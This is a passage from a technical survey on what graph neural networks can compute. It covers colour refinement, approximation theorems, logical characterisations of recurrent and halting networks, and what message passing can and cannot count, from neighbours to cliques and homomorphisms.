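The guarantee does not consistently raise or lower accuracy here. The two versions of SheafDEQ have similar accuracy on Sums and MNIST Terrain. The implicit network is about as accurate as they are on Sums but much less accurate on MNIST Terrain and Coordinates. Its contraction condition may not be the cause of that gap, because the network also treats all neighbours alike.

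A second test separates contraction from another possible cause of poor long-range performance. The task is to sort 1,500 nodes into three communities from noisy observations, on graphs where most edges join nodes of the same community. When 10% of the edges were rewired to run between communities, SheafDEQ and the implicit network both reached a median accuracy of about 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A layered network with different weights in each layer reached 71%, though its five runs ranged from 42% to 80%. Bourgerie and colleagues suggest that information has to travel further on these graphs and that using different weights in each layer may help. The Loop Transformer, which has no contraction condition, reached only 40%, so reusing the same weights in every round is a more likely explanation for the low scores than contraction.

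The guarantee helped more clearly when the calculation at test time differed from the one used in training. The Loop Transformer, trained with 20 rounds, eventually lost accuracy as the rounds continued towards 100, while SheafDEQ kept its accuracy. The version without the guarantee also kept its accuracy, even though its states kept changing more. Bourgerie and colleagues attribute its stable accuracy to the flat ends of the tanh function.

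The two versions of SheafDEQ, with and without the guarantee, performed differently only when communication was delayed. When each node updated at least once every five time steps and used information up to two steps old, the guaranteed version's outputs differed from those of the synchronised calculation by about 0.07%. The difference was about 4% without the guarantee and about 7% for the Loop Transformer.

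## Does the result carry over to networks without a fixed point?

Most current graph neural networks apply a fixed number of layers instead of iterating to a fixed point. On graphs of bounded size, the 2009 theorem carries over to them almost unchanged. But no fixed number of layers is enough to compute even a simple property such as reachability on graphs of every size. Several researchers have therefore returned to repeating one update, but without the contraction condition.

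### Layered networks match colour refinement

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) proved in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds of refinement have the same state after t layers, whatever the weights. For whole graphs, Xu and colleagues likewise proved that if a network gives two graphs different outputs, colour refinement distinguishes them too. Both results correspond to the negative half of the 2009 theorem.

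Both papers also prove a converse. Morris and colleagues show that, for every labelled graph and every t, some choice of weights makes the states after t layers group the nodes exactly as the colours do. This holds even for a simple layer that adds a weighted copy of the node's own state to a weighted sum of its neighbours' states and applies an activation function. The starting vectors for different labels only have to be linearly independent. However, the weights may depend on the graph.

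Xu and colleagues instead give conditions under which one network works for many graphs. The network must have enough layers, and AGGREGATE, COMBINE and the readout must be injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. If the labels come from a countable set and the number of neighbours is bounded, a sum Σ f(x_u) over the neighbours can be injective for a suitable f, such as the digit code from the 2009 proof.

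The update must also keep the node's own state apart from the sum. Xu and colleagues show that the expression

(1 + ε) f(x_n) + Σ f(x_u)

determines both if ε is irrational. To see why, let all values of f be rational, as they are in the digit code with γ = 1/20. If two nodes had the same total but different values f(x_n), one could solve for ε and would get a fraction. So the values f(x_n) must be equal, and then the two sums over neighbours are equal as well.

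### From separating graphs to approximating functions

On a finite set of unlabelled graphs, a universal approximation theorem needs only separation, because the output function can assign one value to each colour. Real-valued labels require a further argument, and Azizian and Lelarge (2020) used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for this in *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*. The theorem applies to a family of continuous functions on a compact set, where the family contains the constants and is closed under sums and products. In the version needed here, the family can approximate, with a small error on the whole set, every continuous function that gives two points the same value whenever all members of the family do.

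Graph neural networks nearly form such a family. Two networks can run side by side in separate components of the state, and the readout can add their outputs or approximately multiply them. The inputs the family separates therefore determine which functions it can approximate, and it separates the same inputs as colour refinement. The argument allows a different network for each pair of inputs, so the weaker converse of Morris and colleagues is enough.

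For functions with one output per node, *On Representing Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a version with an extra condition. If every function in the family gives two nodes of a graph equal outputs, the target must also give them equal outputs.

D'Inverno and colleagues instead adapted the 2009 proof. Their theorem covers connected graphs with at most r nodes and any measurable target that preserves unfolding equivalence. For every choice of P, ε and λ, some layered network with 2r − 1 layers and one number per node has an error greater than ε with probability at most λ.

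| | 2009 theorem | Azizian and Lelarge | D'Inverno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | one update, repeated to a fixed point | layered | layered |
| Targets | measurable | continuous | measurable |
| Labels | any real vectors | from a compact set | any real vectors |
| Graphs | any size | one size, with a separate theorem for varying sizes | connected, at most r nodes |
| Error at most ε | except with probability λ | on every input | except with probability λ |
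| Number of layers | rounds continue until the states settle | not specified | 2r − 1 |
| Numbers per state | 1 | not specified | 1 |

D'Inverno and colleagues go too far when they write that all earlier results for modern networks were about outputs for whole graphs, because Azizian and Lelarge had also proved an equivariant theorem, the type that covers outputs at nodes. The advances by D'Inverno and colleagues are that their result covers discontinuous targets and gives an explicit number of layers.

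Their first theorem allows any continuously differentiable functions inside the layers. A second replaces these functions with neural networks from a class that can approximate every continuous choice of AGGREGATE, COMBINE and readout. Taken literally, the definition of this class requires a small error on all real inputs, which ordinary feedforward networks cannot achieve. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) point out in *Repetition Makes Perfect* that, for example, no ReLU network approximates x² on all natural numbers. A small error on a bounded range should be enough, since the network is allowed to fail on rare inputs with very large labels.

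The theorem also gives some guidance on architecture. The network inside each layer generally needs at least one hidden layer of its own. D'Inverno and colleagues add in their preprint that several simpler layers in a row can sometimes replace one such layer, provided each node keeps access to its previous state. The readout can be simpler if the states have more than one component, because the layers can then prepare the output.

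### What a readout adds, and other kinds of graph

A readout for the whole graph can count the nodes of each colour and combine information from separate components, but it cannot distinguish the six-node ring from the two triangles.

The readout also reduces the number of layers needed. According to D'Inverno and colleagues, r layers are enough for outputs on whole graphs, while outputs at nodes need 2r − 1. In the earlier pair of five-node rows with arrows, a readout can use the first difference, which appears in round 5, whereas the two copies of node 1 don't differ until round 9.

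*Weisfeiler-Lehman goes Dynamic* extends the approximation theorem to graphs with labelled edges. AGGREGATE then receives each neighbour's state and the label of the connecting edge, and colour refinement uses the same information. The paper represents a graph that changes over time as a sequence of snapshots. These can be merged into a single static graph that labels every node and edge with its whole history.

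### What a fixed number of layers cannot see

Using 2r − 1 layers is enough for graphs with up to r nodes, but any fixed number k of layers is too few for some larger graph.

On a path of k + 1 edges, a network with k layers gives the node at one end the same output whether or not the far end is red, so it cannot detect whether a red node is reachable. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic* (Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev, 2024) uses reachability as its example of a simple classifier that layered networks cannot express.

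### Logic for networks that work on every size

Rosenbluth and Grohe consider uniform expressiveness, which requires one fixed network for graphs of every size. This is the most meaningful notion for practice because a network trained on small graphs could then also work on larger ones.

Logic gives a precise description of many functions that one layered network can compute. Graded modal logic builds formulas from node labels with "and", "or", "not" and the operator ◇_k, where ◇_k φ means that at least k neighbours satisfy φ. For example,

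◇_2 ◇_1 red

is true at a node if at least two of its neighbours have a red neighbour. Let r_n be 1 at red nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let clip(s) = min(1, max(0, s)), which two ReLU units can compute as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). A network with two layers evaluates the formula:

y_n = clip(Σ r_u), summed over the neighbours u of n

z_n = clip(Σ y_u − 1), summed over the neighbours u of n

In the triangle with a tail, suppose only C is red. The first layer gives y = 1 at A, B and D, the neighbours of C, and y = 0 at C. In the second layer, the sums are 1 at A and B, 3 at C and 0 at D, so z is 1 only at C. The same weights work on every graph, regardless of how many nodes it has or how many neighbours each node has.

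Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a layered network can compute every formula of graded modal logic in this way, with one layer for each level of nesting. The converse holds for properties definable in first-order logic. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Otto that if such a property preserves unfolding equivalence (logicians call this invariance under graded bisimulation), then some formula of graded modal logic defines it.

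Layered networks can also compute properties outside first-order logic. One layer can test whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones:

x_n = clip(Σ (r_u − b_u)), summed over the neighbours u of n

where b_u is 1 at blue nodes and 0 elsewhere. No formula of graded modal logic expresses this. If K is the largest number that occurs in its operators, the formula cannot distinguish the centre of a star with K + 1 red and K blue neighbours from one with K red and K + 1 blue neighbours.

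First-order logic with counting can compare such numbers directly, for instance as

#{u : u is a red neighbour of n} > #{u : u is a blue neighbour of n}

Grohe used a restricted form of this logic, which counts only among neighbours, to study the descriptive complexity of graph neural networks (the logic needed to define what they compute). With some built-in relations on numbers, the restricted logic defines exactly the properties that fixed-depth networks can compute if their size may grow polynomially with the graph. Fixed-depth circuits can compute all of these properties using threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The network for red and blue neighbours also makes a threshold comparison.

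### How many nodes can one network tell apart?

One fixed network usually separates far fewer nodes than colour refinement. *Lost in Aggregation* (Rosenbluth, 2026) proves that with most conceivable aggregation functions, the number of classes a network can distinguish grows only polynomially with the number of nodes. Two rounds of colour refinement produce at least exponentially many classes.

Suppose a ReLU network uses sums and rational weights, and the labels are zeros and ones. After k layers, every component of a state is a fraction with a fixed denominator, and its size is at most a constant times n^k. There are only polynomially many such fractions, and a state has a fixed number of components, so the number of possible states is also polynomial in n.

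Suppose a node has m neighbours, each linked to any number of nodes in a shared set of m further nodes. After two rounds of colour refinement, the first node's colour records how many neighbours each of its neighbours has. With m = 10, there are 184,756 possible collections of these numbers, although the graph has only 21 nodes.

The theorems of Morris and Xu still hold because they either allow the network to change with the graphs or use functions that no fixed ReLU network computes on all graphs. The network of Bravo and colleagues separates nodes in graphs of every size. It needs exact real numbers because its activation function produces states without a common denominator.

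### Reachability without contraction

A network that repeats one layer can compute reachability on every graph. Let x_n start at 1 for red nodes and 0 for all others, and repeat

x_n ← clip(x_n + Σ x_u), summed over the neighbours u of n

The value 1 spreads one step per round and never decreases. In a graph with N nodes, the states stop changing after at most N − 1 rounds, and x_n is then 1 exactly when a red node is reachable from node n.

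This update has a fixed point but is not a contraction, because a contraction has only one fixed point and this update can have more. On a ring without red nodes, for example, all 0s and all 1s are both fixed points. The update gives the correct solution, all 0s, because the states start at 0. The 2009 network therefore fails on long paths because its update is a contraction, not because it uses a fixed point.

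Without contraction, states may also fail to settle, and a node's state of 0 might still change in the next round. Researchers have proposed several rules for when to read the output. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026) uses a general halting function, which includes layered networks as the special case where halting depends only on the number of layers applied.

### Reading the output in the limit

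In the model of Pflueger and colleagues, the rounds continue forever, and a node counts as positive if its classification is "yes" from some round onwards. AGGREGATE and COMBINE may be any functions. Bollen and colleagues note that such a network can express every yes-or-no function that preserves unfolding equivalence.

Suppose there are finitely many possible labels and the state of node n after t rounds records the tree T_n(t). The classification function returns the correct answer for a node with the same depth-t tree in the smallest graph that contains such a node. If the real graph has N nodes, this smallest graph has at most N. From round 2N − 1 onward, equal trees imply that the two nodes are unfolding equivalent, so the answer is correct.

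This is the 2009 class restricted to yes-or-no outputs, but a single network now computes each function exactly on graphs of every size. However, the functions in the layers need not be computable, and there is no general way to tell whether an answer has become final. Pflueger and colleagues also study networks that receive the number of nodes as an input. These are strictly more expressive, since they can use that number to distinguish a triangle from a six-node ring.

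Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, use another rule: a node counts as positive if its state ever reaches a chosen set of accepting vectors. With real numbers and arbitrary functions, such networks express exactly the countably infinite disjunctions of formulas in graded modal logic. Reachability is one example:

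red ∨ ◇_1 red ∨ ◇_1 ◇_1 red ∨ …

This class is smaller than the 2009 class. The opposite property, that no red node is reachable, preserves unfolding equivalence but is not such a disjunction. If it were, some formula in the disjunction would be true at a node of an unlabelled triangle. That formula depends only on nodes within some fixed number d of steps, so it would also be true at a node in a long ring whose only red node is more than d steps away, even though the property is false there.

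With floating-point numbers, each network has only finitely many possible states. These networks correspond to a logic that repeatedly applies a finite set of rules from graded modal logic. They can compute reachability, but not whether a node has an even number of neighbours, because the rules can count only up to a fixed number. Networks with real numbers can compute this property, which is expressed by the infinite disjunction "exactly 0 neighbours, or exactly 2, or exactly 4, …".

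Bollen and colleagues report, however, that the versions with real and floating-point numbers express the same classifiers when the property is definable in monadic second-order logic, which can refer to individual nodes and to sets of nodes.

### Networks that stop

The networks of Rosenbluth and Grohe compute a "finished" bit for each node, and a node's output is final when its bit first becomes 1, so the states don't have to reach a fixed point. The networks use sums, ReLU and finite-precision weights, and receive the number of nodes as part of the input.

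On graphs whose labels are strings of bits, such networks can compute every computable function that gives the same output to nodes with the same colour in graphs of equal size. In the proof, the network first stores the node's unfolding tree compactly by keeping only one copy of each repeated subtree. It then uses this record to reconstruct, in polynomial time, a graph that has a node of the same colour. Running the desired algorithm on the reconstructed graph gives the right output because the function has the same value at both nodes. The extra time and memory grow only polynomially.

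Compared with the 2009 class, these networks gain functions that depend on the number of nodes and lose those that no program can compute. For each remaining function, a single network gives exact answers on graphs of every size, although the theorem does not cover arbitrary real-valued labels.

If each node stops separately, the network must be given the number of nodes. Suppose a network without this number could decide whether a red node is reachable. On an unlabelled triangle, a node would output "no" after some number of rounds t. Now take a long ring that is unlabelled except for one red node. A node more than t steps from the red one has the same states through round t as the triangle node, so it would wrongly output "no" too. A network given the number of nodes N can avoid this error by running for N − 1 rounds, which is long enough for information from any reachable red node to arrive.

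Bollen and colleagues replace this information with a shared stopping rule. A node's state determines whether the node is ready to stop, and the network stops in the first round in which all nodes are ready. In the long ring, nodes close to the red one can keep the whole network running until the 1s have reached every node.

With this rule, ReLU networks that use sums can compute every formula of the graded μ-calculus. This logic adds two operators to graded modal logic, μ for the smallest set of nodes that satisfies a recursive definition and ν for the largest. Reachability becomes a finite formula:

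μX.(red ∨ ◇_1 X)

It defines the smallest set X that contains every red node and every node with a neighbour in X. The opposite property uses ν, so this logic includes both.

Formulas can also nest one recursive definition in another, and the outer one may then use an inner result that is not yet final. Bollen and colleagues solve this by evaluating every recursive definition for exactly k steps, checking whether the result is stable, and trying again with a larger k if it is not. A stable result is always correct, and on every finite graph the procedure stops after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of nodes.

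Every formula of the graded μ-calculus defines a function in the 2009 class, but the formulas cover only a small part of the class, because there are only countably many of them and the class contains uncountably many yes-or-no functions, even on unlabelled graphs.

Bollen and colleagues also state that any classifier computed by a halting network preserves unfolding equivalence. This is true on connected graphs but not in general, because the stopping rule can carry information between components. Suppose a node labelled a is always ready to stop, a node labelled b is ready only after one round, and the output is 1 if at least one round has run. An isolated node labelled a then has output 0 when it is the whole graph and 1 when the graph also contains an isolated node labelled b, although its unfolding tree is the same in both graphs.

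### Networks that settle by themselves

*On Halting vs Converging in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (Bollen and Vansummeren, 2026) returns to networks whose states all settle, but does not require a contraction. On undirected graphs, these converging networks can express exactly the same classifiers as the halting networks that preserve unfolding equivalence. This holds even for ReLU networks with sums, so converging networks of this kind can compute the whole graded μ-calculus without an external stopping signal. A "traffic-light" protocol coordinates nodes that become ready to stop at different times.

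Bollen and Vansummeren conclude that, among properties definable in monadic second-order logic, converging networks express exactly the graded μ-calculus. Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, considers it established that they express all of the graded μ-calculus, but says the claim that they express nothing more within this logic depends on a still unproved extension of a theorem by Janin and Walukiewicz. The restriction to monadic second-order logic is necessary because the network that compares red and blue neighbours computes a property outside the graded μ-calculus.

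One cannot generally tell from the weights whether a network will settle. Bonet gives checkable conditions for networks that take the maximum over neighbours and so ignore how many neighbours share a state. In one such network, a matrix A multiplies the node's own state and a matrix B multiplies the maximum over its neighbours. The update is a contraction if the absolute values in each row of A add up to at most a, those in each row of B add up to at most b, and a + b is below 1. If a network is known to settle, non-negative weights and suitable starting values can replace this condition, as in the reachability example when a maximum replaces the sum.

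When there are also finitely many possible final states and they meet some ordering conditions, the networks express exactly the properties built by combining reachability properties with "and", "or" and "not", such as "a red node is reachable and no green node is". Bonet also wrote programs that translate networks into formulas and back. The results agreed with a separate evaluation of the formulas in all 9,960 checks on random graphs, which covered 13 properties.

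These networks cannot determine whether a walk along a graph's arrows from a given node can continue forever. A single node with an arrow to itself and the first node of a long path have the same unfolding tree until the path ends. Bonet shows that both cases follow the same sequence of possible final states, which stops changing after some number of steps K. If the path has at least K arrows, its first node therefore ends in the same state as the node with the loop, although only the loop allows an endless walk.

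The 2009 class contains this property, because the two unfolding trees differ at the depth where the path ends. The halting networks of Bollen and colleagues can compute it too, since νX.◇_1 X is a formula of the graded μ-calculus. Bollen and Vansummeren's converging networks use counters that grow with the graph, so their final states are not limited to a finite set. Bollen and Vansummeren's proof covers only undirected graphs, and it is an open question whether Bonet's limit also applies to those graphs.

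## What can the network count, from neighbours to cliques?

A graph neural network can count a node's neighbours exactly, but no choice of weights lets it tell in every graph whether a node lies on a triangle. The unfolding tree determines whether the network can compute other quantities that look about as simple, such as the number of nodes two steps away. Scarselli and colleagues trained networks on several such quantities in 2009, including two that do not preserve unfolding equivalence.

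### Neighbours: sum, mean and maximum

A node's degree, or number of neighbours, is the number of branches at the root of its unfolding tree. The network can therefore compute it in one round by adding 1 for each neighbour.

The mean or maximum of the same contributions is 1 at every node that has a neighbour. On an unlabelled graph, all nodes start with the same vector, and as Xu and colleagues point out, a mean or maximum over identical vectors returns that vector. By induction, all nodes have the same vector as each other in every layer. In the unlabelled triangle with a tail, a sum of ones gives 2 at A and B, 3 at C and 1 at D, but a network that takes means gives all four nodes the same vector.

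Labels make means and maxima more informative, but both still lose the counts:

| States of the neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 4 | 10 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The mean depends only on the proportions of the different states, so duplicating every neighbour does not change it. The maximum ignores repeats. The plain sum also gives the same result for the first and last rows, but a network can avoid this by encoding each state before adding, for example with the digit code from the 2009 proof. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that no encoding of the states fixes the mean or the maximum. If the degree is part of the label, a network can in principle recover the sum by multiplying the mean by the degree, but this does not work for the maximum.

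How sum, mean and maximum aggregation rank in expressive power depends on whether one network has to work on graphs of every size. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) ranks the mean above the maximum and below the sum when the network may change with the size of the graph. Networks with a maximum can then test whether some neighbour has a property, those with a mean whether at least a given share of the neighbours has it, and those with a sum whether at least k neighbours have it. Networks with a mean can also perform the maximum's test because, among at most N neighbours, some neighbour is red exactly when the share of red neighbours is at least 1/N.

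When a single network must work on all graphs, the mean becomes the least expressive aggregation, at least for properties definable in monadic second-order logic and when the functions in the layers are continuous. If one of a node's d neighbours is red, the mean is 1/d, which can be arbitrarily close to 0. A threshold at the end of the network can still separate 1/d from 0, but no continuous function maps every 1/d to 1 and 0 to 0. The next layer would need those values to test whether every neighbour has a red neighbour. The sum avoids this problem because clip(Σ r_u) is 1 whenever at least one neighbour is red. According to *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026), sum networks can express every yes-or-no property of nodes that maximum networks can, provided the nodes have no identifiers.

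Marking one node in the input lets a mean network count that node's neighbours. Suppose the node carries a mark that no other node has, and it counts as its own neighbour. Among its d neighbours, the mean of the marks is 1/d and the mean of the blue labels is b/d, where b is the number of blue neighbours. The network can then test whether b is at least 3 by checking that b/d − 3/d is not negative. Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026) show in *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* that such marks let a mean network test even polynomial conditions on the numbers of nodes in the whole graph.

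A network that may also average over the whole graph can check whether b² ≤ g, where b and g are now the numbers of blue and green nodes among all N nodes. Averaging gives it b/N from the blue labels and 1/N from the mark. Each node then computes ReLU(b/N + b_n − 1), where b_n is 1 at blue nodes and 0 elsewhere, so blue nodes hold b/N and all others hold 0. Averaging these values over the graph gives b²/N². In the same way, giving each green node the value 1/N and averaging yields g/N², and the network compares the two. The same weights work for every N because the averages never exceed 1. Conditions on a node's own neighbours are harder. For these, Sälzer and colleagues need either regular graphs or an additional sum or maximum, and for nested conditions they also need a tree-like structure.

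Even with sums, a fixed ReLU network cannot compute some simple functions of the degree, such as whether it is even. One layer computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so beyond some degree it follows a single line and cannot keep alternating between "even" and "odd". A network that allows arbitrary continuous functions can use cos(πx), which is 1 at every even integer and −1 at every odd one. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* uses evenness to prove that sum networks with ReLU are strictly weaker than sum networks with arbitrary continuous functions.

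### Walks and the nodes they reach

A walk follows edges from node to node and may repeat nodes and edges. To count the two-step walks that start at n, the network adds up the degrees of n's neighbours. More generally, if all states start at 1 and every layer replaces each node's state with the sum of its neighbours' states, then x_n after k layers is the number of k-step walks from n.

The network can also count walks by the labels they pass. For two-step walks that go through a red node to a blue one, each red node first counts its blue neighbours, and every node then adds up the counts of its red neighbours. Chen, Chen and Bruna, in *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs*, use a type of labelled walk to separate graph neural networks from a design that needs less computation. That design first spreads the labels through the graph by fixed matrix operations, then applies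 a feedforward network at each node. Each walk contributes only the label at its far end, not those along the way.

The number of distinct nodes that these walks reach is a different matter. Every neighbour u of n offers one walk straight back to n, so the number of two-step walks that end elsewhere is

Σ (degree of u − 1), summed over the neighbours u of n

This equals the number of distinct second-order neighbours unless two of the walks end at the same node, in which case n lies on a ring of four nodes. In an unlabelled 4-ring, the two walks that don't return to their starting node both end at the opposite node, so each node has one second-order neighbour. In a 5-ring, the two walks end at different nodes, so each node has two. Every node in both rings has two neighbours, so all their unfolding trees are the same. Any network therefore gives the same output for every node and is off by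 at least 1/2 on one of the rings.

For the same reason, a network cannot determine whether a node belongs to a 5-clique. Let K5 be the graph consisting of a single 5-clique, and let K4,4 be the graph with two groups of four nodes in which each node is joined to all four nodes of the other group and to none of its own. K4,4 contains no triangle, so it contains no 5-clique. But every node in both graphs has four neighbours, so they all unfold into the same tree, in which every node has four branches below it. A network that outputs "yes" for the nodes of K5 must therefore output "yes" for those of K4,4 too. For outputs on whole graphs, a readout can distinguish K5 from K4,4 by their number of nodes, but it cannot distinguish eight copies of K5 from five copies of K4,4, because both have 40 nodes with the same unfolding tree.

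Cycles cause all of these failures. Scarselli and colleagues also gave their network a task about the depth of trees, where such failures cannot occur. A tree is its own universal cover, so two nodes with the same unfolding tree occupy the same place in the same tree. When all the input graphs are trees, any function of the nodes that ignores their numbering therefore preserves unfolding equivalence.

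### What the 2009 networks learned

For the first task, Scarselli and colleagues trained the network on a single graph with 500 nodes to output each node's number of neighbours. With 20 hidden units, the error was at most 5% on 99.04% of the test nodes. The network can represent this function exactly, so the larger errors on the other nodes come from training.

The same network design was less accurate at counting distinct second-order neighbours. It came within 5% on 72.48% of the test nodes and within 10% on 88.48%. Part of this accuracy may come from counting walks, since the formula above is exact for nodes with no 4-ring passing through them and nearly exact for nodes with only a few.

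The clique experiment used 2,000 graphs of 20 nodes each, and the network had to decide whether each node belonged to a 5-clique. The best network classified 90.74% of the nodes correctly, whereas always answering "no" would be right for 71.8%. A feedforward network that received only the node's degree reached 81.56%, because a node with fewer than four neighbours cannot be in a 5-clique and a node with many neighbours is more likely to be in one.

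| Method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| Degree only | 81.56% | 18.44% |
| Best graph neural network | 90.74% | 9.26% |

The degree alone thus accounts for about half of the improvement over always answering "no". *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (2023) warns that on ordinary datasets a method may score misleadingly well by picking up a property that accompanies a substructure, without identifying the substructure itself. The paper introduces *BREC*, a set of deliberately difficult graphs, in response to this kind of problem. Comparing against the degree baseline accounts for one such property, but not for others that a graph neural network can compute, such as the degrees of a node's neighbours.

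### Why train on functions outside the class?

Scarselli and colleagues experimented with two functions that their own theorem excludes over the set of all graphs. The experiments used random graphs, where the exclusion need not apply.

Two nodes rarely have the same unfolding tree in random graphs, so some network of the 2009 model can be right on nearly all of the data even for a function that does not preserve unfolding equivalence. When two nodes of one graph do have the same tree, they are often interchangeable, so the correct answer is the same for both.

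By this argument, ties explain little of the 9.26% error on cliques or of the misses on second-order neighbours, so these errors must come mostly from learning and network size.

By the same argument, a high score on random graphs would not show that a network can detect cliques in general. The network could score perfectly by recognising the unfolding trees of nodes that happen to be in cliques, and still give K5 and K4,4 the same answer.

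Later experiments show a similar gap between an easy and a hard count. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, trained several networks on random graphs to count triangles and 3-stars (a centre with three of its neighbours). They divided the squared error by the variance of the true counts, so that always predicting the average count would score 1. These are the best of five runs on graphs in which each edge is present independently with the same probability:

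| Network | Triangles | 3-stars |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, an averaging network | 0.678 | 0.436 |
| Sum network of Xu and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.00016 |
| PPGN, which works on pairs of nodes | 0.00000005 | 0.00004 |

No network of the first two types can count triangles on all graphs, but the sum network still explains almost 88% of the variance in triangle counts. The number of triangles in a random graph depends strongly on the number of edges, which a sum network can count. Its error on 3-stars is several hundred times smaller than on triangles. The averaging network does poorly on both, which is consistent with the mean discarding the number of neighbours.

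### Counting copies of a small graph

To count triangles, stars or cliques, the network has to count the copies of a fixed small graph F (the pattern) in a large graph G. The subgraph count includes every choice of nodes and edges in G that forms F, even if G has further edges between the chosen nodes. The induced subgraph count excludes copies with such further edges. A triangle, for example, contains three paths of three nodes as subgraphs but none as an induced subgraph, because the ends of each path are joined.

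Chen and colleagues define an architecture as able to count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different counts, some choice of weights gives the graphs different outputs. They prove that this is equivalent to being able to approximate the count. By this definition, message passing cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, however it is labelled. For each such pattern, they construct two graphs with different counts that no message-passing network can tell apart.

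For subgraph counts, they prove that the network can handle stars, with or without labels. In the unlabelled case, a star with s leaves needs a centre and s of its neighbours, so the number of stars is

Σ C(deg(v), s), summed over all nodes v of G

where C(a, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of a. With s = 2, this gives the number of three-node paths. It is 6 for both the six-node ring and the two triangles. The induced counts are 6 and 0.

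The complete list for unlabelled graphs is very short. In *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018) prove that colour refinement determines the subgraph counts of stars and of the pattern with two separate edges, and of nothing else, apart from adding isolated nodes to these patterns. Two edges either share a node or don't, so the second count is

C(number of edges, 2) − number of three-node paths

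Both counts can be computed from the list of degrees alone. So for counting copies of a single unlabelled pattern, the deeper levels of the unfolding trees add no information beyond the first level.

Arvind and colleagues show that detecting a pattern is hardly easier than counting it. Only three patterns can be detected but not counted: a three-node path with a separate edge, a three-node path with two separate edges, and two separate three-node paths. For the first and third, any graph without the pattern is so restricted that colour refinement distinguishes it from every other graph. The second has exactly two exceptions, the six-node ring and the pair of triangles. These don't affect detection, because the pattern has seven nodes and cannot fit into either.

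The proof that no pattern with a cycle can be detected generalises the examples with rings and cliques. Let the pattern F have f nodes and contain a cycle of length m. A clique of f nodes contains F, and each of its nodes has f − 1 neighbours. By a standard result on random regular graphs, there is another graph in which every node also has f − 1 neighbours but every cycle is longer than m, so it cannot contain F. With enough copies of each graph, the two collections have the same number of nodes, and no network can tell them apart. For a triangle, the second graph can be the six-node ring. For a 5-clique, it can be K4,4, whose shortest cycle has four nodes, whereas a 5-clique contains triangles.

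### Properties of cycles

Many questions about graphs depend on cycles without naming a specific pattern. In *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020) prove that message passing cannot decide a graph's girth (shortest cycle length), circumference (longest cycle length), diameter or total number of cycles. It also cannot decide whether two of the graph's cycles share an edge, or whether the graph contains a clique of a given size, for any size of three or more nodes. Deciding a property here means giving different outputs to any two graphs that differ in it, so one pair of graphs that differ in the property but receive the same output is enough to prove that message passing cannot decide it.

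One of their pairs consists of a ring of eight nodes, labelled A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D in order, and two separate rings of four nodes, each labelled A, B, C, D. In both graphs every A is next to a B and a D, and the other labels are just as regular, so colour refinement stops at once without telling the graphs apart. Yet the girth and circumference are both 8 in the first graph and 4 in the second, and the first graph has one cycle while the second has two. Labels therefore don't help to distinguish graphs if they repeat in the same pattern as the ties.

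Numbering each node's neighbours helps only sometimes. Garg and colleagues give a numbering that lets a network tell a six-node ring from two triangles, though the clockwise numbering described earlier does not. For the properties listed above, they find numberings under which the network cannot tell the two graphs in each pair apart. DimeNet, a network for molecules that uses distances and the angles between edges, can tell the eight-node ring from the two smaller rings because the angles differ. But Garg and colleagues construct other pairs of graphs to show that it cannot determine girth, circumference, diameter or the number of cycles.

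### Counting maps instead of copies

Colour refinement can count only a few patterns, yet it distinguishes almost all graphs, so it must record a great deal that these subgraph counts do not capture. A slightly different kind of count describes exactly what it records.

A homomorphism from F to G maps each node of F to a node of G and each edge of F to an edge of G. Unlike in a copy, several nodes of F may map to the same node of G. Let hom(F, G) be the number of homomorphisms from F to G. If F is a path with k edges, a homomorphism is a walk of k steps in G. If F is a triangle, hom(F, G) is 0 when G is the six-node ring and 12 when G is the two triangles, since F can map onto each triangle in six ways.

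Colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs G and H if and only if hom(T, G) = hom(T, H) for every tree T. *Caterpillar GNN* (2025) traces the connection to work by Dvořák in 2010. *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018) proves it using unfolding trees.

One direction is a calculation that a layered network could carry out itself. Choose a root for T, and let c_v(T) be the number of homomorphisms that take the root to node v. If T is a single node, c_v(T) = 1. Otherwise let T_1, …, T_m be the subtrees below the root. Each of them can start at any neighbour of v, independently of the others, so

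c_v(T) = product over i = 1, …, m of (Σ c_u(T_i), summed over the neighbours u of v)

Induction on the height of T shows that c_v(T) depends only on the unfolding tree of v. Summing c_v(T) over all nodes v gives hom(T, G). Two graphs with the same collection of unfolding trees therefore have the same homomorphism counts for every T.

In the other direction, one has to recover the unfolding trees from the counts. For depth 1, stars are enough. A star with s leaves has deg(v)^s homomorphisms that take its centre to v, so if N_t is the number of nodes with t neighbours, the star's total count is

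Σ t^s N_t, summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

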